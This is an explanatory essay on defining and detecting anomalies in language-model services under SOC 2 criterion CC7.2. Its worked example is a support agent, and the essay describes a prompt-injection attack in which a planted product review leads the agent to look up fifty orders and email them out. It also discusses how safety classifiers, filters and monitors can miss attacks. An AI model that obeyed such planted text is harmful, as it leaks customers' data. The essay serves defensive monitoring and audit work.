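# Anomaly detection for language-model services under SOC 2 criterion CC7.2

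## SOC 2, criterion CC7.2 and the parts of a language-model service

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a report by an independent accountant on a service company's controls over security and related matters such as availability and privacy. Companies that run software for other companies commission these reports to show to customers, who usually cannot inspect the systems themselves. According to Underhill's *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (2026), large buyers increasingly use the reports to judge a vendor's security before buying.

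The accountant judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes. One of these criteria, CC7.2, requires a company to monitor its systems for anomalies and to analyse those it finds.

For an ordinary web application, security teams mostly agree on what to look for, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, a burst of failed passwords, or an unknown program on a server. A service built on a language model can go wrong in ways these checks would miss. For example, an attacker can do damage with an ordinary account and carefully worded text. The model can also give different but acceptable answers to the same question. Neither CC7.2 nor the guidance beneath it defines "anomaly", so a company that runs such a service has to define the term itself.

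### Who issues the report, and the two types

The company's management writes a description of its system and of the controls over it. An independent certified public accountant (CPA) examines those controls and issues the report, which includes an opinion on them. The accountant's independence limits how much help the company can expect. According to a footnote in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), accountants may threaten their independence if they design or install information systems for a client whose controls they also examine. The accountant can criticise a company's definition of an anomaly, but would be unwise to write it or to build the detector.

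The criteria cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), a guide from a compliance consultancy, explains that security is the foundation. Companies add the other four as their services and customers require. CC stands for "common criteria", which apply whichever categories a company picks. An auditor may leave out a criterion that is irrelevant to the service but rarely does, so nearly every SOC 2 examination includes CC7.2.

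Seventeen of the common criteria restate principles from a framework by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Accountants mostly know that framework from work on financial reporting, as IAS Plus' *AICPA proposed revision of trust services criteria* points out. The AICPA added supplemental criteria for more technical matters, including CC7.2, which belongs to a group on system operations.

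SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls, as designed on a given date, would satisfy the criteria if they worked as described. A Type 2 report covers a period, commonly three to twelve months. In it, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout that period, and lists the tests and their results.

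For a Type 1 report, a company can show a written rule for what counts as an anomaly and a detector that applies it. For a Type 2 report, the detector must have run for the whole period the report covers, and somebody must have dealt with its alerts. During that period, the company may have rewritten its prompts more than once, and its supplier may have replaced the model. Such changes can make the detector nearly useless even if nobody has altered it.

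### CC7.2 clause by clause

Under the first half of CC7.2, the company "monitors system components and the operation of those components for anomalies". The AICPA lists the components of a system as infrastructure, data and software in a neighbouring criterion on capacity. In a language-model service, these include the servers, the model, the documents the service searches and the code that carries out the model's requests. The company must also monitor how these components operate. A model can run on healthy servers with all the right files in place and still produce a stream of refunds that no policy allows, which a check on the components alone would miss.

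The criterion then narrows the duty further, to anomalies "indicative of malicious acts, natural disasters, and errors". A company has to look only for anomalies that could point to one of those causes, which is difficult because the cause is usually unknown when the anomaly first appears. Security work focuses mostly on malicious acts, but for a language model the duty to look for errors may be more demanding. The criterion doesn't limit "errors" to human mistakes, so on a plain reading the word covers both an engineer's careless edit to a prompt and a wrong action by the model when no person has made a mistake.

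The acts, disasters and errors must also be ones "affecting the entity's ability to meet its objectives". The phrase is abstract because the same criteria are also used in other kinds of examination, such as those of manufacturers and their supply chains. The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, the objectives are the company's system requirements and its commitments to customers. Commitments are what management has told customers about how the system will perform, typically in contracts, service-level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. System requirements are how the system must function for the company to keep those commitments and comply with the relevant laws and industry guidelines.

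Two companies can therefore rent the same model but have different monitoring obligations to their customers. If a company has promised that its assistant will never give medical advice, a rise in medical answers is relevant to its objectives, but the same rise is normal for a company that sells an assistant to clinics.

The second half of CC7.2 requires that "anomalies are analyzed to determine whether they represent security events". A detector cannot satisfy this requirement by itself. A person or a defined procedure must examine the anomaly and decide whether it is a security event, and an auditor will want evidence that this happened.

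CC7.2 requires the company to monitor for signs of disasters and errors as well as attacks, but to analyze anomalies only to determine whether they are security events. Security events can still include errors, because the AICPA describes security broadly. Its list of what security controls prevent or detect includes system failure, incorrect processing and misuse of software, as well as theft and improper access. A model that sends one customer's address to another can therefore produce a security event even when no attacker is involved. A clumsy or unhelpful answer would normally not be a security event. It could still matter under processing integrity, the category concerned with whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized, if the company has chosen to include that category in its report.

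CC7.1, the criterion before CC7.2, covers detecting configuration changes that introduce vulnerabilities and checking whether the system is susceptible to newly discovered vulnerabilities. CC7.3, the criterion after CC7.2, requires the company to evaluate whether a security event has caused or could cause a failure to meet its objectives. Such an event is a security incident, and CC7.4 requires a defined programme for responding to these incidents.

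### The four points of focus

Under each criterion the AICPA lists points of focus, which are characteristics meant to guide judgement. CC7.2 has four in the March 2020 edition:

- *Implements Detection Policies, Procedures, and Tools.* The company defines how it detects anomalies, and puts tools on its infrastructure and software that do so. The AICPA suggests a governance process with resources behind it, intelligence on new threats and vulnerabilities, and logs of unusual activity.
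- *Designs Detection Measures.* The company designs its detection to catch anomalies that could come from six kinds of actual or attempted trouble: a breach of physical barriers, unauthorized actions by authorized staff, the use of compromised credentials, unauthorized access from outside the system, the compromise of an authorized outside party, and the connection or installation of unauthorized hardware or software.
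- *Implements Filters to Analyze Anomalies.* Management has procedures to filter, summarise and analyse anomalies, so that the security events among them come to light.
- *Monitors Detection Tools for Effective Operation.* Management checks that the detection tools themselves work.

You can test a conventional detector that looks for a known malicious file by giving it a copy of that file. A detector for odd prompts compares them with past traffic, and it can keep running every night without an error message long after changes in traffic have made that comparison meaningless.

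Companies do not have to follow any of the four points of focus. The AICPA writes that some points of focus may not suit a given company, that management may customise them or substitute other characteristics, and that using the criteria does not require anyone to assess whether each point has been addressed. The accounting firm Baker Tilly writes in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* that the company and its auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

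This freedom helps a company that rents all its computing and has no physical barriers of its own to monitor. But a company that has installed a tool for each of the four points has not necessarily done enough. The auditor's opinion concerns the criterion, and tools that cannot detect the most likely attack on the service are weak evidence that the company meets it.

The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 and released them with a new guide for practitioners, according to Baker Tilly's *AICPA releases updated SOC 2 guide*. The criteria kept their 2017 title. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) describes additions that include points on software patches, resilience requirements when a system changes, and threats to data recovery. EY connects the threats to data recovery with the rise in ransomware. These are the concerns of a conventional hosted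 service. Tevora confirms that the 2017 criteria with the 2022 points of focus were still the published version in August 2026.

### One request through a support agent

A hypothetical company sells online shops a customer-support agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions as well as write text. Forty shops use the agent, and it handles about 10,000 sessions a day. It has four tools: `lookup_order` fetches an order from a shop's database, `issue_refund` pays money back, `send_email` writes to an address, and `escalate` hands the session to a human. The agent may refund up to $100 without a person's approval. In its contracts, the company commits that the agent will disclose order details only to the shopper who placed the order and will pay refunds only within each shop's rules.

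A shopper types: my lamp arrived broken, can I have my money back? The request then passes through the service as follows.

1. The service starts with the *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that the company has written. It describes the agent's role, the shop's refund rules and the four tools. The shopper never sees it.
2. The service adds the *user prompt*, which is the shopper's message, together with any earlier messages in the session.
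3. A search component looks through the shop's help pages, product pages and customer reviews for passages related to the message, and adds the best matches. This is the *retrieved text*.
4. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of text and generates a *tool call*: a request, in a fixed format, to run `lookup_order` with the shopper's order number. The model does not touch the database. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the query and appends the result to the text.
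5. The model runs again on the longer text and generates the next tool call, perhaps `issue_refund` for $38 and then `send_email` with a confirmation. This loop continues until the model generates a reply instead of a call.
6. The reply is the *output*. Before the shopper sees it, a *safety classifier*, a second and usually smaller model, labels it as allowed or disallowed under a written policy. If the label is "disallowed", the service withholds the reply and sends a stock message or calls `escalate`. Many services run a classifier on the incoming prompt as well.

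The ordered record of all this, from the prompts through the calls and their results to the output, is the *trace* of the session.

Two features of this process cause most of the difficulty for CC7.2, and the first is randomness. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each piece, it computes a probability for every candidate token and, in most services, picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same complaint about the same lamp can therefore lead to a refund after one lookup on Monday, and to a clarifying question, two lookups and then a refund on Tuesday. Both traces are acceptable, so a rule that reported every departure from Monday's trace would produce more alerts than reviewers could handle.

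Instructions and data also reach the model through the same channel. The system prompt comes from the company, the user prompt comes from a stranger, and in a shop with open reviews, the retrieved text can come from anyone. Developers mark the boundaries between these parts and train models to give the system prompt priority, but the model still processes everything as text, and the training does not always work.

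Suppose someone posts a review of the lamp that tells the agent to look up the last fifty orders and email them to an outside address. When another shopper asks about the lamp, the search component retrieves the review, and the model may generate the calls that the review describes. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

Conventional monitoring would probably detect very little. The agent uses its own valid credentials for every call, the database queries are routine, and no unknown program runs. The six kinds of trouble in the AICPA's point of focus on detection measures do not fit the case well. The closest is unauthorized action by authorized staff, but the agent is software, and the shopper whose question triggered the action has done nothing wrong. Because management may customise a point of focus, the company can add a seventh kind for authorized software that acts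 on unauthorized instructions. CC7.2 itself already covers the attack, since a malicious act has affected the company's ability to keep a commitment about order details.

The trace contains signs of the attack. The review is unusual text for a prompt about lamps, and legitimate sessions hardly ever include fifty lookups followed by an email to a stranger. But the safety classifier may flag nothing, because the reply to the innocent shopper can be polite. A different attack could leave the opposite pattern. If hundreds of accounts try to make the agent produce abusive text, each prompt may look unremarkable and the agent may make no tool calls, yet the *flag rate*, the share of outputs that the classifier labels as disallowed in a given period, may climb within the hour.

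The other two causes in CC7.2, natural disasters and errors, can also produce anomalies in the same agent. If a flood at a data centre takes a shop's order database offline, the agent's traces fill up with failed lookups and repeated attempts. An engineer who shortens the system prompt might accidentally delete the sentence about the refund window, and the agent would then start refunding purchases from two years ago. Each refund would be below $100 and look normal on its own, so only a comparison with earlier weeks would show the change. In all of these cases, the company learns that something is unusual before it knows the cause, which is presumably why the criterion separates monitoring from analysis.

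The company in the example may well not own the model. Many such firms send each request to a model provider, and a change at the provider can alter the agent's behaviour even if the company changes nothing. Under SOC 2, this is partly a vendor risk, which criterion CC9.2 covers. But the company whose controls the report covers still has the duty under CC7.2, and its customers will hold it responsible for strange refunds, whoever trained the model.

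### The proposed 2027 criteria

The AICPA has proposed revising the criteria to mention AI explicitly. In a news release on 28 October 2026, which Targeted News Service carried the next day, it asked for comments on an exposure draft, a proposed text published for public comment before adoption. Its SOC 2 Working Group is taking comments until 15 January 2027. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) also reports this deadline.

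Much of the draft is reorganisation. It would combine overlapping concepts, drop criteria that are no longer needed, add requirements in areas that need more attention and make the wording consistent, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The AI material comes in the form of new points of focus. Umesh lists seven subjects:

- AI governance
- model monitoring
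- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, which means tampering with the data from which a model learns
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- management of training data
- risks from automated decision-making

Model monitoring and prompt manipulation both apply directly to the support agent. The poisoned review is a case of prompt manipulation, and model monitoring ought to catch the gradual rise in refunds after the prompt edit. Umesh does not assign either subject to a numbered criterion or mention CC7.2, so a company needs to check the draft, and later the final text, to see whether the sentence about anomalies keeps its wording and number. Since the draft merges and removes criteria, a company should not build its documents around the label "CC7.2" alone.

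If points of focus keep their present status, a company will be able to satisfy the new criteria without addressing each AI point, provided its controls meet the criterion each point falls under. In practice, an auditor who sees "prompt manipulation" listed will ask what the company does about it, and a company with no answer will need a good reason why the subject does not apply. Anyone who runs an agent that reads text from strangers would struggle to give one.

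If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. Until then the 2017 criteria still apply, and an examination that starts in mid-2027 will normally use the CC7.2 sentence above.

Some advice published before the October draft is now out of date. Tevora's guide said, accurately at the time, that nobody knew when the next criteria would appear or what they would contain, and that AI governance was only one of several reasonable guesses. *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG's announcement of a webcast on the coming changes, was closer to the draft. KPMG expected restructured criteria, new or enhanced considerations for AI, and criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and for SOC 3, a shorter report that leaves out the auditor's detailed tests. If the AICPA does tailor the text in this way, it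 could replace the abstract phrase about an entity's objectives with a plain reference to customer commitments, which would make the link to a support agent's contracts easier to see.

Two other AICPA projects from the same autumn are easy to confuse with this one. In November 2026 the institute asked for comments on an update to its description criteria, the rules for how management describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Customers can learn from that description whether the examination covers the model, the search component and the tools. In October the AICPA joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, which the partners present as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell,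 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A shop that buys the support agent may also ask for that certification, but it would still look to the SOC 2 report for the auditor's opinion on controls under CC7.2.

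## What counts as an anomaly in a language-model service

A company that has to define "anomaly" for itself needs a definition that other people can test. It can define an *anomaly* as an observation that differs from a stated baseline by more than a stated threshold, where the *baseline* is the company's record of normal behaviour. Once the company has written down the baseline and threshold, an auditor can apply the definition to a day of the support agent's logs and check whether the detector reported the same cases. "Unusual activity" is too vague to test this way, because two engineers who read the same logs would list different cases.

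### Anomalies, policy violations and security events

The definition deliberately does not require harm. Suppose a shopper pastes a Welsh poem into the chat and asks whether a lamp would look good beside a framed copy. The prompt is an anomaly because the support agent has never received anything similar, even though it breaks no rules and harms no one.

A *policy violation* is a breach of a rule, however common. Suppose that since launch the agent has paid about one in thirty of the refund requests that arrive a few days after the shop's deadline. A detector that compares this week with last month will report none of these refunds, because the rate was the same last month. To find them, the company has to check refunds against the rule, for example with ordinary code that compares the purchase date with the refund window before paying.

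Someone has to analyze an anomaly to determine whether it is a *security event*. When the poisoned review makes the agent look up fifty orders and email them to a stranger, the detector can report only that the session is very unlike other sessions. The company can call it a security event after a reviewer has read the trace, found the planted instructions and concluded that an outsider was trying to get order data.

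That attack is also an anomaly and a policy violation, but a company that monitored for only one of these would miss many problems. Rule checks don't catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for, and a fault that was there from the start won't show up in a comparison with past behavior.

The safety classifier has features of both methods. It checks each output against a written policy, which requires no history, but the company can also track how often it flags outputs and compare that rate with past rates. If the classifier normally flags about 50 of the agent's outputs a day, 50 flags in one hour would be an anomaly, but a 51st flag in a day would not.

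### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

The survey *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) sorts anomalies into three types, which fit the three signals in a language-model service fairly well.

A *point anomaly* is a single observation that stands out from all the others, such as the Welsh poem. To find the poem, a detector needs only the prompt and a collection of earlier prompts.

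A *contextual anomaly* is an observation that would be normal in other circumstances. In the standard example, a temperature near freezing is ordinary in January but very odd in June. The date sets the context, and the detector evaluates the temperature. For the support agent, the shopper's request and the earlier calls set the context, and the detector evaluates the next tool call. A call to `issue_refund` for $38 is routine for the agent. If the shopper has only asked how tall the lamp is, the same call is wrong, and a detector that just counted refunds would miss it.

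A *collective anomaly* is a group of related observations that is unusual as a group, even if each observation is ordinary. In a heart trace, a low reading is normal, but a long unbroken run of them is not. A jump in the flag rate is similar, because the classifier flags some outputs every day, and a reviewer couldn't tell from any one of them that hundreds of accounts had started to attack the agent within the same hour.

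The same signal can be a different type of anomaly depending on what the company treats as one observation. Fifty lookups in a session are a collective anomaly if the detector examines calls one at a time. If it instead records the number of lookups per session, a count of 50 is a point anomaly and much easier to find. An hourly flag rate is also a single number, so simple methods for point anomalies can handle it. The company should therefore decide what to treat as one observation before it chooses a detection method.

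### The seven elements of a written definition

For each signal, the written definition needs seven elements:

1. *Population*: the observations that the company examines. If the population is "user prompts", it leaves out the poisoned review, which reaches the model as retrieved text.
2. *Statistic*: the number that the detector computes for each observation.
3. *Baseline*: the past observations that supply the comparison, with their dates.
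4. *Threshold*: how far from the baseline the statistic must be before the detector reports it.
5. *Time window*: the period that each value of the statistic covers. "Eight flagged outputs" means little without "in an hour".
6. *Owner*: the role that answers for the alerts.
7. *Required response*: what the owner must do, how soon, and what the owner must record.

Accountants who test a definition of an anomaly will recognise part of this list. Under PI1.1, a processing-integrity criterion, the AICPA describes how a company should define data that it supplies as part of a service. The description includes the population of events, the unit of measurement, the period, the uncertainty, and the factors that decide which items are included or excluded. PI1.1 does not apply to alerts, and it has no equivalent of a threshold, an owner or a response.

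Here is one complete entry for each signal in the support agent. The numbers are illustrative, and the flag-rate entry assumes one output per session and a normal flag rate of 0.5%.

| Element | Unusual prompt | Unexpected tool call | Changed flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Every user prompt, and every retrieved passage the first time the search component returns it | Every tool call in every session, including failed calls | Every output that the safety classifier labels, across all forty shops |
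| Statistic | Distance in meaning from the text to the most similar texts in the baseline | Share of baseline sessions with the same type of request in which the same tool, with the same kind of argument, followed the same previous call | Number of outputs labelled "disallowed" |
| Baseline | Prompts and passages from the previous 30 days, without confirmed attacks | Sessions from the previous 30 days; after a change of model or system prompt, the 30 days before the change, until the owner approves a new baseline | The previous four weeks, with an average of about two flagged outputs an hour |
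| Threshold | Farther away than 99.9% of baseline texts of the same kind | Below 1 in 1,000 | Eight or more in an hour, or none in a day |
| Time window | Each text on arrival | Each call, with the session so far as context | Each clock hour; each calendar day for the "none" rule |
| Owner | Security engineer on call | Engineer responsible for the agent | Head of trust and safety |
| Required response | Read the text within one working day; record whether it is harmless, an attempted attack or unclear | Hold any refund or email until a person approves it; review the trace within four hours; record whether the cause is an attack, an error or harmless variation | Read all the flagged outputs within two hours; record whether the cause is an attack, a change in the model or classifier, or a change in traffic |

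In all three entries, the response ends with a recorded finding. The owner uses this finding to decide whether the anomaly is a security event, as the second half of CC7.2 requires.

Several of these choices are open to reasonable disagreement. For example, the company keeps the baseline for tool calls frozen after a change because an engineer might accidentally delete the sentence about the refund window from the system prompt. If the company reset the baseline after every edit to the prompt, refunds on two-year-old purchases would become part of normal behaviour within days, and the detector would stop reporting them. The drawback of freezing it is that every harmless edit causes a burst of false alerts until the owner approves the new baseline.

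The entry for prompts pools all forty shops, which hides differences between them. Questions about blades are routine for a shop that sells fishing knives but unusual for one that sells lamps. Separate baselines would fix this, but each would rest on much less data. With 10,000 sessions a day, the average shop has about 250, or 7,500 in 30 days. A 99.9% threshold for one shop would then depend on its seven or eight oddest prompts of the month, so a couple of shoppers with unusual questions could move it.

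The tool-call entry would catch an email to an outside address if the "kind of argument" distinguishes the shopper's own address from others. It might not catch fifty lookups in a row, because one lookup often follows another. The company would need another entry for that, using the number of lookups per session as its statistic.

A normal day has about 50 flagged outputs. If traffic is even through the day and the flags are independent of one another, chance alone would produce eight in an hour about once a month. The rule for a day with no flags is needed because the most likely explanation is that the classifier has stopped working, and customers would not complain about that.

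### Whether unsafe outputs belong under CC7.2

The first two signals are easy to defend as security monitoring. The flag rate is more contentious, because a safety classifier mostly screens for abusive, dangerous or otherwise unsuitable text, and a model can produce such text without an attacker. Suppose the company has promised the shops that the agent will not insult their customers, and it then insults one who did nothing to provoke it.

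On a narrow reading, CC7.2 covers only security anomalies. The insult exposed no information and damaged no system, so it would be a matter of quality or processing integrity. On a broad reading, the insult is one of the "errors" that the criterion mentions, and the company must monitor for such errors because they affect its ability to keep its promise of safe outputs.

The criterion's first half favours the broad reading. It refers to "errors" without qualification, and in a SOC 2 examination the "objectives" that errors can affect include commitments to customers. The AICPA also describes the criteria on system operations as covering how a company "detects and mitigates processing deviations, including logical and physical security deviations". The word "including" implies that some processing deviations are not security deviations. It would also be odd to require a company to analyse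 anomalies to find out which are security events if every anomaly were already a security matter.

The narrow reading has better support elsewhere in the AICPA's document. The glossary defines a security event as an occurrence that arises from "actual or attempted unauthorized access or use by internal or external parties" and that harms or could harm information or systems. CC7.2 uses "security events" even though the glossary also has a wider term, *system event*, which includes failures of the system "to process data as designed".

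The AICPA also explains, using a physical access criterion as an example, that a criterion applies only as it relates to the categories within the examination's scope. By the same logic, a company that has chosen only the security category need not use CC7.2 to monitor whether its model's output is polite. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, notes that the 2022 edition did not change the criteria themselves, so the March 2020 wording of CC7.2 still applies.

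Redundancy is a weak argument for the narrow reading. Its supporters could say that if CC7.2 covered every error, the processing-integrity criteria would not need a point of focus on detecting and correcting production errors. But overlap between the common criteria and the others is evidently normal. The availability criteria, for example, have a point of focus on anomalies from environmental threats, even though CC7.2 already mentions natural disasters.

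The definition of a security event covers an address that the agent sends to the wrong shopper. The recipient gains access that nobody approved and that breaks a confidentiality commitment, which meets the AICPA's definition of unauthorized access. The refunds on two-year-old purchases are harder to classify. They look like a system event, but the AICPA's broad description of security includes "incorrect processing", so a company and its auditor could disagree about them in good faith.

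On balance, the broad reading is right about what a company must monitor when the relevant promise falls within the examination's categories. The narrow reading is right that an insult without an attacker is not a security event, and probably right that a security-only examination doesn't cover it. Under either reading, the company should monitor the flag rate. The cause of a rise is unknown at first and could be an attack, a faulty update or irritable users during a holiday, and CC7.2 calls for monitoring signals that could indicate malicious acts.

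The dispute therefore matters mainly after the analysis. If the reviewer finds an innocent cause, the company needs a place to record the anomaly as "error, not a security event" and someone to pass it to. It would also be sensible to agree with the auditor on which promises the definition covers before the examination period starts.

### What other standards ask for

Standards written specifically for AI are clearer than CC7.2 about what to observe, but most are no clearer about how unusual an observation has to be to count as an anomaly.

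HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security, has a requirement close to CC7.2 for assessments that include its AI security option. A company must monitor a model's inputs and outputs at least monthly "for anomalies indicative of attacks or compromise", and must also check that its filters and other guardrails work as expected. This wording almost explicitly adopts the narrow reading, since it mentions attacks but not errors. Assessors examine whether the company has a policy and a procedure, has put them into practice, measures how well they perform and deals with any problems found. The requirement gives no baseline or threshold, and monthly is a very low minimum. The support agent handles about 300,000 sessions a month, so an attacker could use a planted review to collect orders for weeks before anyone looked. The requirement also covers prompts and responses but does not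 mention tool calls, where that attack is easiest to see.

The research organisation RAND calls for faster detection and response in its list of security controls for AI systems. The list includes automated anomaly detection that blocks potentially malicious traffic, and continuous monitoring for unusual inputs or outputs that indicate security problems. RAND connects the monitoring with prompt injection, attempts to overload the model, and inputs designed to manipulate its behaviour. It lists both controls for models that a company builds into its internal products. For external products, which include the support agent, it instead lists regular monitoring for "suspicious activities". It isn't obvious why an agent that takes messages from strangers should need weaker controls.

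The most detailed requirements come from OWASP, a non-profit known for its web security standards. An early version of its standard for language-model applications had only two requirements in the chapter *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection*. One covers anomalies in usage, such as unexpected spikes or departures from typical output. The other covers signs that the system prompt has leaked, such as the appearance of a *canary token*, a unique string that the company plants in the prompt. A canary token should never appear in an output, so a single appearance is enough to flag. The check therefore needs no baseline and is a rule in the sense used above.

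OWASP's later project is much more specific. A draft of its monitoring chapter, which survives in a partly Japanese edition as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, asks companies to detect:

- unusual conversation patterns, excessive retries and systematic probing;
- conversations in which no single turn is openly malicious but the whole shows signs of an attack;
- consumption of tokens, per user and per session, above a defined threshold;
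- an abnormal ratio of output tokens to input tokens;
- changes in the distribution of inputs, using statistically validated methods.

The item on whole conversations describes a collective anomaly, and OWASP reserves it for the highest of three levels of assurance. In the draft, OWASP also asks companies to document their baseline performance profiles and keep them under version control. This covers one of the seven elements better than anything in the AICPA's text. Several items concern accuracy and error rates, so OWASP's idea of an anomaly is closer to the broad reading.

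Under another item in the draft, companies should distinguish sudden, unexplained changes in behaviour from gradual, expected drift, and escalate the sudden ones. This would be useful for the support agent, because a model provider can replace the model overnight. But a company shouldn't treat every gradual change as expected. After the faulty edit to the system prompt, for example, refunds might climb slowly as shoppers discover that the agent accepts old purchases.

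OWASP has since published a stable version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, in which monitoring is now chapter 12. OWASP advises anyone who cites a requirement to include the version, because requirement numbers can change. It recommends at least the middle level for most production systems.

The US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), comes closest to addressing thresholds. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may calibrate its thresholds to the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, its expected variability and how fast it changes. Monitoring may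 cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

Ordinary security standards don't account for expected variability. A threshold that suits a payment program with one correct answer would produce too many alerts for a language model's reviewers to handle. Distinguishing averages from rare events also helps with the three signals, since an average such as the flag rate can stay flat while a single session leaks fifty orders.

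The OCC ties the strength of controls to consequences, not technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. This reasoning would justify a lower alert threshold for the support agent's `issue_refund` and `send_email` calls than for its `lookup_order` calls, even though the same model requests all three. However, the framework creates no requirements, even for banks, and a company that sells software to lamp shops is free to ignore it.

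None of these bodies gives a number that a company could copy into its definition of an anomaly. That is probably sensible, because the right number depends heavily on traffic and on how much harm a missed anomaly would do. But a company that complies with any of them still has to do the main work of choosing that number itself.

### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports having companies continuously monitor and update the security of AI systems, rather than rely on a sufficiently good prompt filter.

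NIST researcher Vassilev (2025) gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapting Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev considers a policy that blocks certain prompts, and a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. The argument has four steps.

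1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Now write a search program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
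4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would have output a prompt that no such program can output. So it never succeeds, and the checker can never verify the statement, although the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from these steps. The checker cannot verify a fact about the length of the programs that output a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that fact. The argument takes its prompts from the set that the policy already blocks. The theorem would also be true of a filter that refused every prompt, and no attack would get past that filter.

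Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept only prompts up to a certain length. The practical argument that accompanies it is more convincing. Even a limited prompt allows so many possible texts that nobody could test them all with the resources available on Earth. Vassilev also cites experimental evidence from a large public competition (Zou and colleagues, 2025). Only about 3% of submitted attacks succeeded, but nearly every agent broke its policies within 10 to 100 attempts. That result should count for more than the theorem when a company decides whether to rely on its filter.

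Vassilev counts anomaly detection and drift detection among the guardrails the limit applies to, so the theorem is not an argument for anomaly detection in particular, either. If the proof did show that every filter has a gap, it would show the same for every detector, including the three in the table above.

Vassilev advises defenders to search for new adversarial prompts and update their policies to cover them, because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. This advice holds without the theorem, and it is the reason to monitor, since monitoring is one way to find such prompts. If the company discovers the poisoned review because of a strange email, it can write a rule against instructions hidden in reviews, remove the affected sessions from its baseline and check whether the prompt detector should have reported the review earlier. The definition of an anomaly will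 then change, so each version needs a date so that an auditor can tell which one applied to a past session.

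## What must be logged and how a baseline is built

A detector can find anomalies only in what the service has recorded. To investigate the poisoned review, a reviewer needs a log that shows which session retrieved it, which calls the agent made next, and which version of the system prompt was in use. If the company did not record these details at the time, it usually cannot recover them later.

### The fields and their OpenTelemetry names

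OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, so tools from different vendors can read the same logs. According to Greptime (2026), it formed a group for generative AI in April 2024 because its fields for web requests and databases did not describe calls to a language model.

The basic record is a *span*, which covers one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. An OpenTelemetry trace usually covers a single request, so a session with several messages consists of several traces that share a conversation identifier.

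The table below lists the fields that the three detectors need. The names come from *Gen AI* and the requirement levels from *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, both from OpenTelemetry. The second page is probably older and lacks some of the fields in the first, so a company should check the levels against the current text. "Opt-in" means that the software leaves the field out unless the company turns it on.

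| Field | OpenTelemetry name and level | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of every span | All three detectors, which need time windows or the order of calls |
| Account | No generative-AI field | The flag count still works, but a reviewer cannot tell one persistent user from hundreds of accounts |
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, required when available | The tool-call detector, because calls from different shoppers run together |
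| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model`, recommended | Tool-call and flag-rate baselines, which mix old and new behaviour |
| System-prompt version | None; `gen_ai.prompt.name` and `gen_ai.agent.version` are the nearest | The same two baselines |
| Token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`, recommended | None of the three, but very long prompts are harder to spot once the text is gone |
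| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name`, recommended | The tool-call detector |
| Tool arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, opt-in | The tool-call detector cannot distinguish an email to the shopper from one to a stranger |
| Classifier score and decision | None specifically; `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` and `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` can hold them | The flag-rate detector needs the decision; the score shows whether a new cut-off caused a change |

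The unusual-prompt detector also needs the prompt or something computed from it. OpenTelemetry's field for prompts, `gen_ai.input.messages`, is opt-in. A company that adopts the OpenTelemetry conventions and keeps the default settings will log tool names but no tool arguments, prompts, or classifier decisions, so only part of one detector will work.

A company may request a model by a general name and receive whichever version the provider currently serves, so it should log both the model it requested and the model named in the response. For the system prompt, it can log a *hash*, a short code computed from the text, which changes whenever someone edits the prompt, even if they forget to update the version number. The company should compute the hash before the service inserts details such as the date, or every day will look like a new version.

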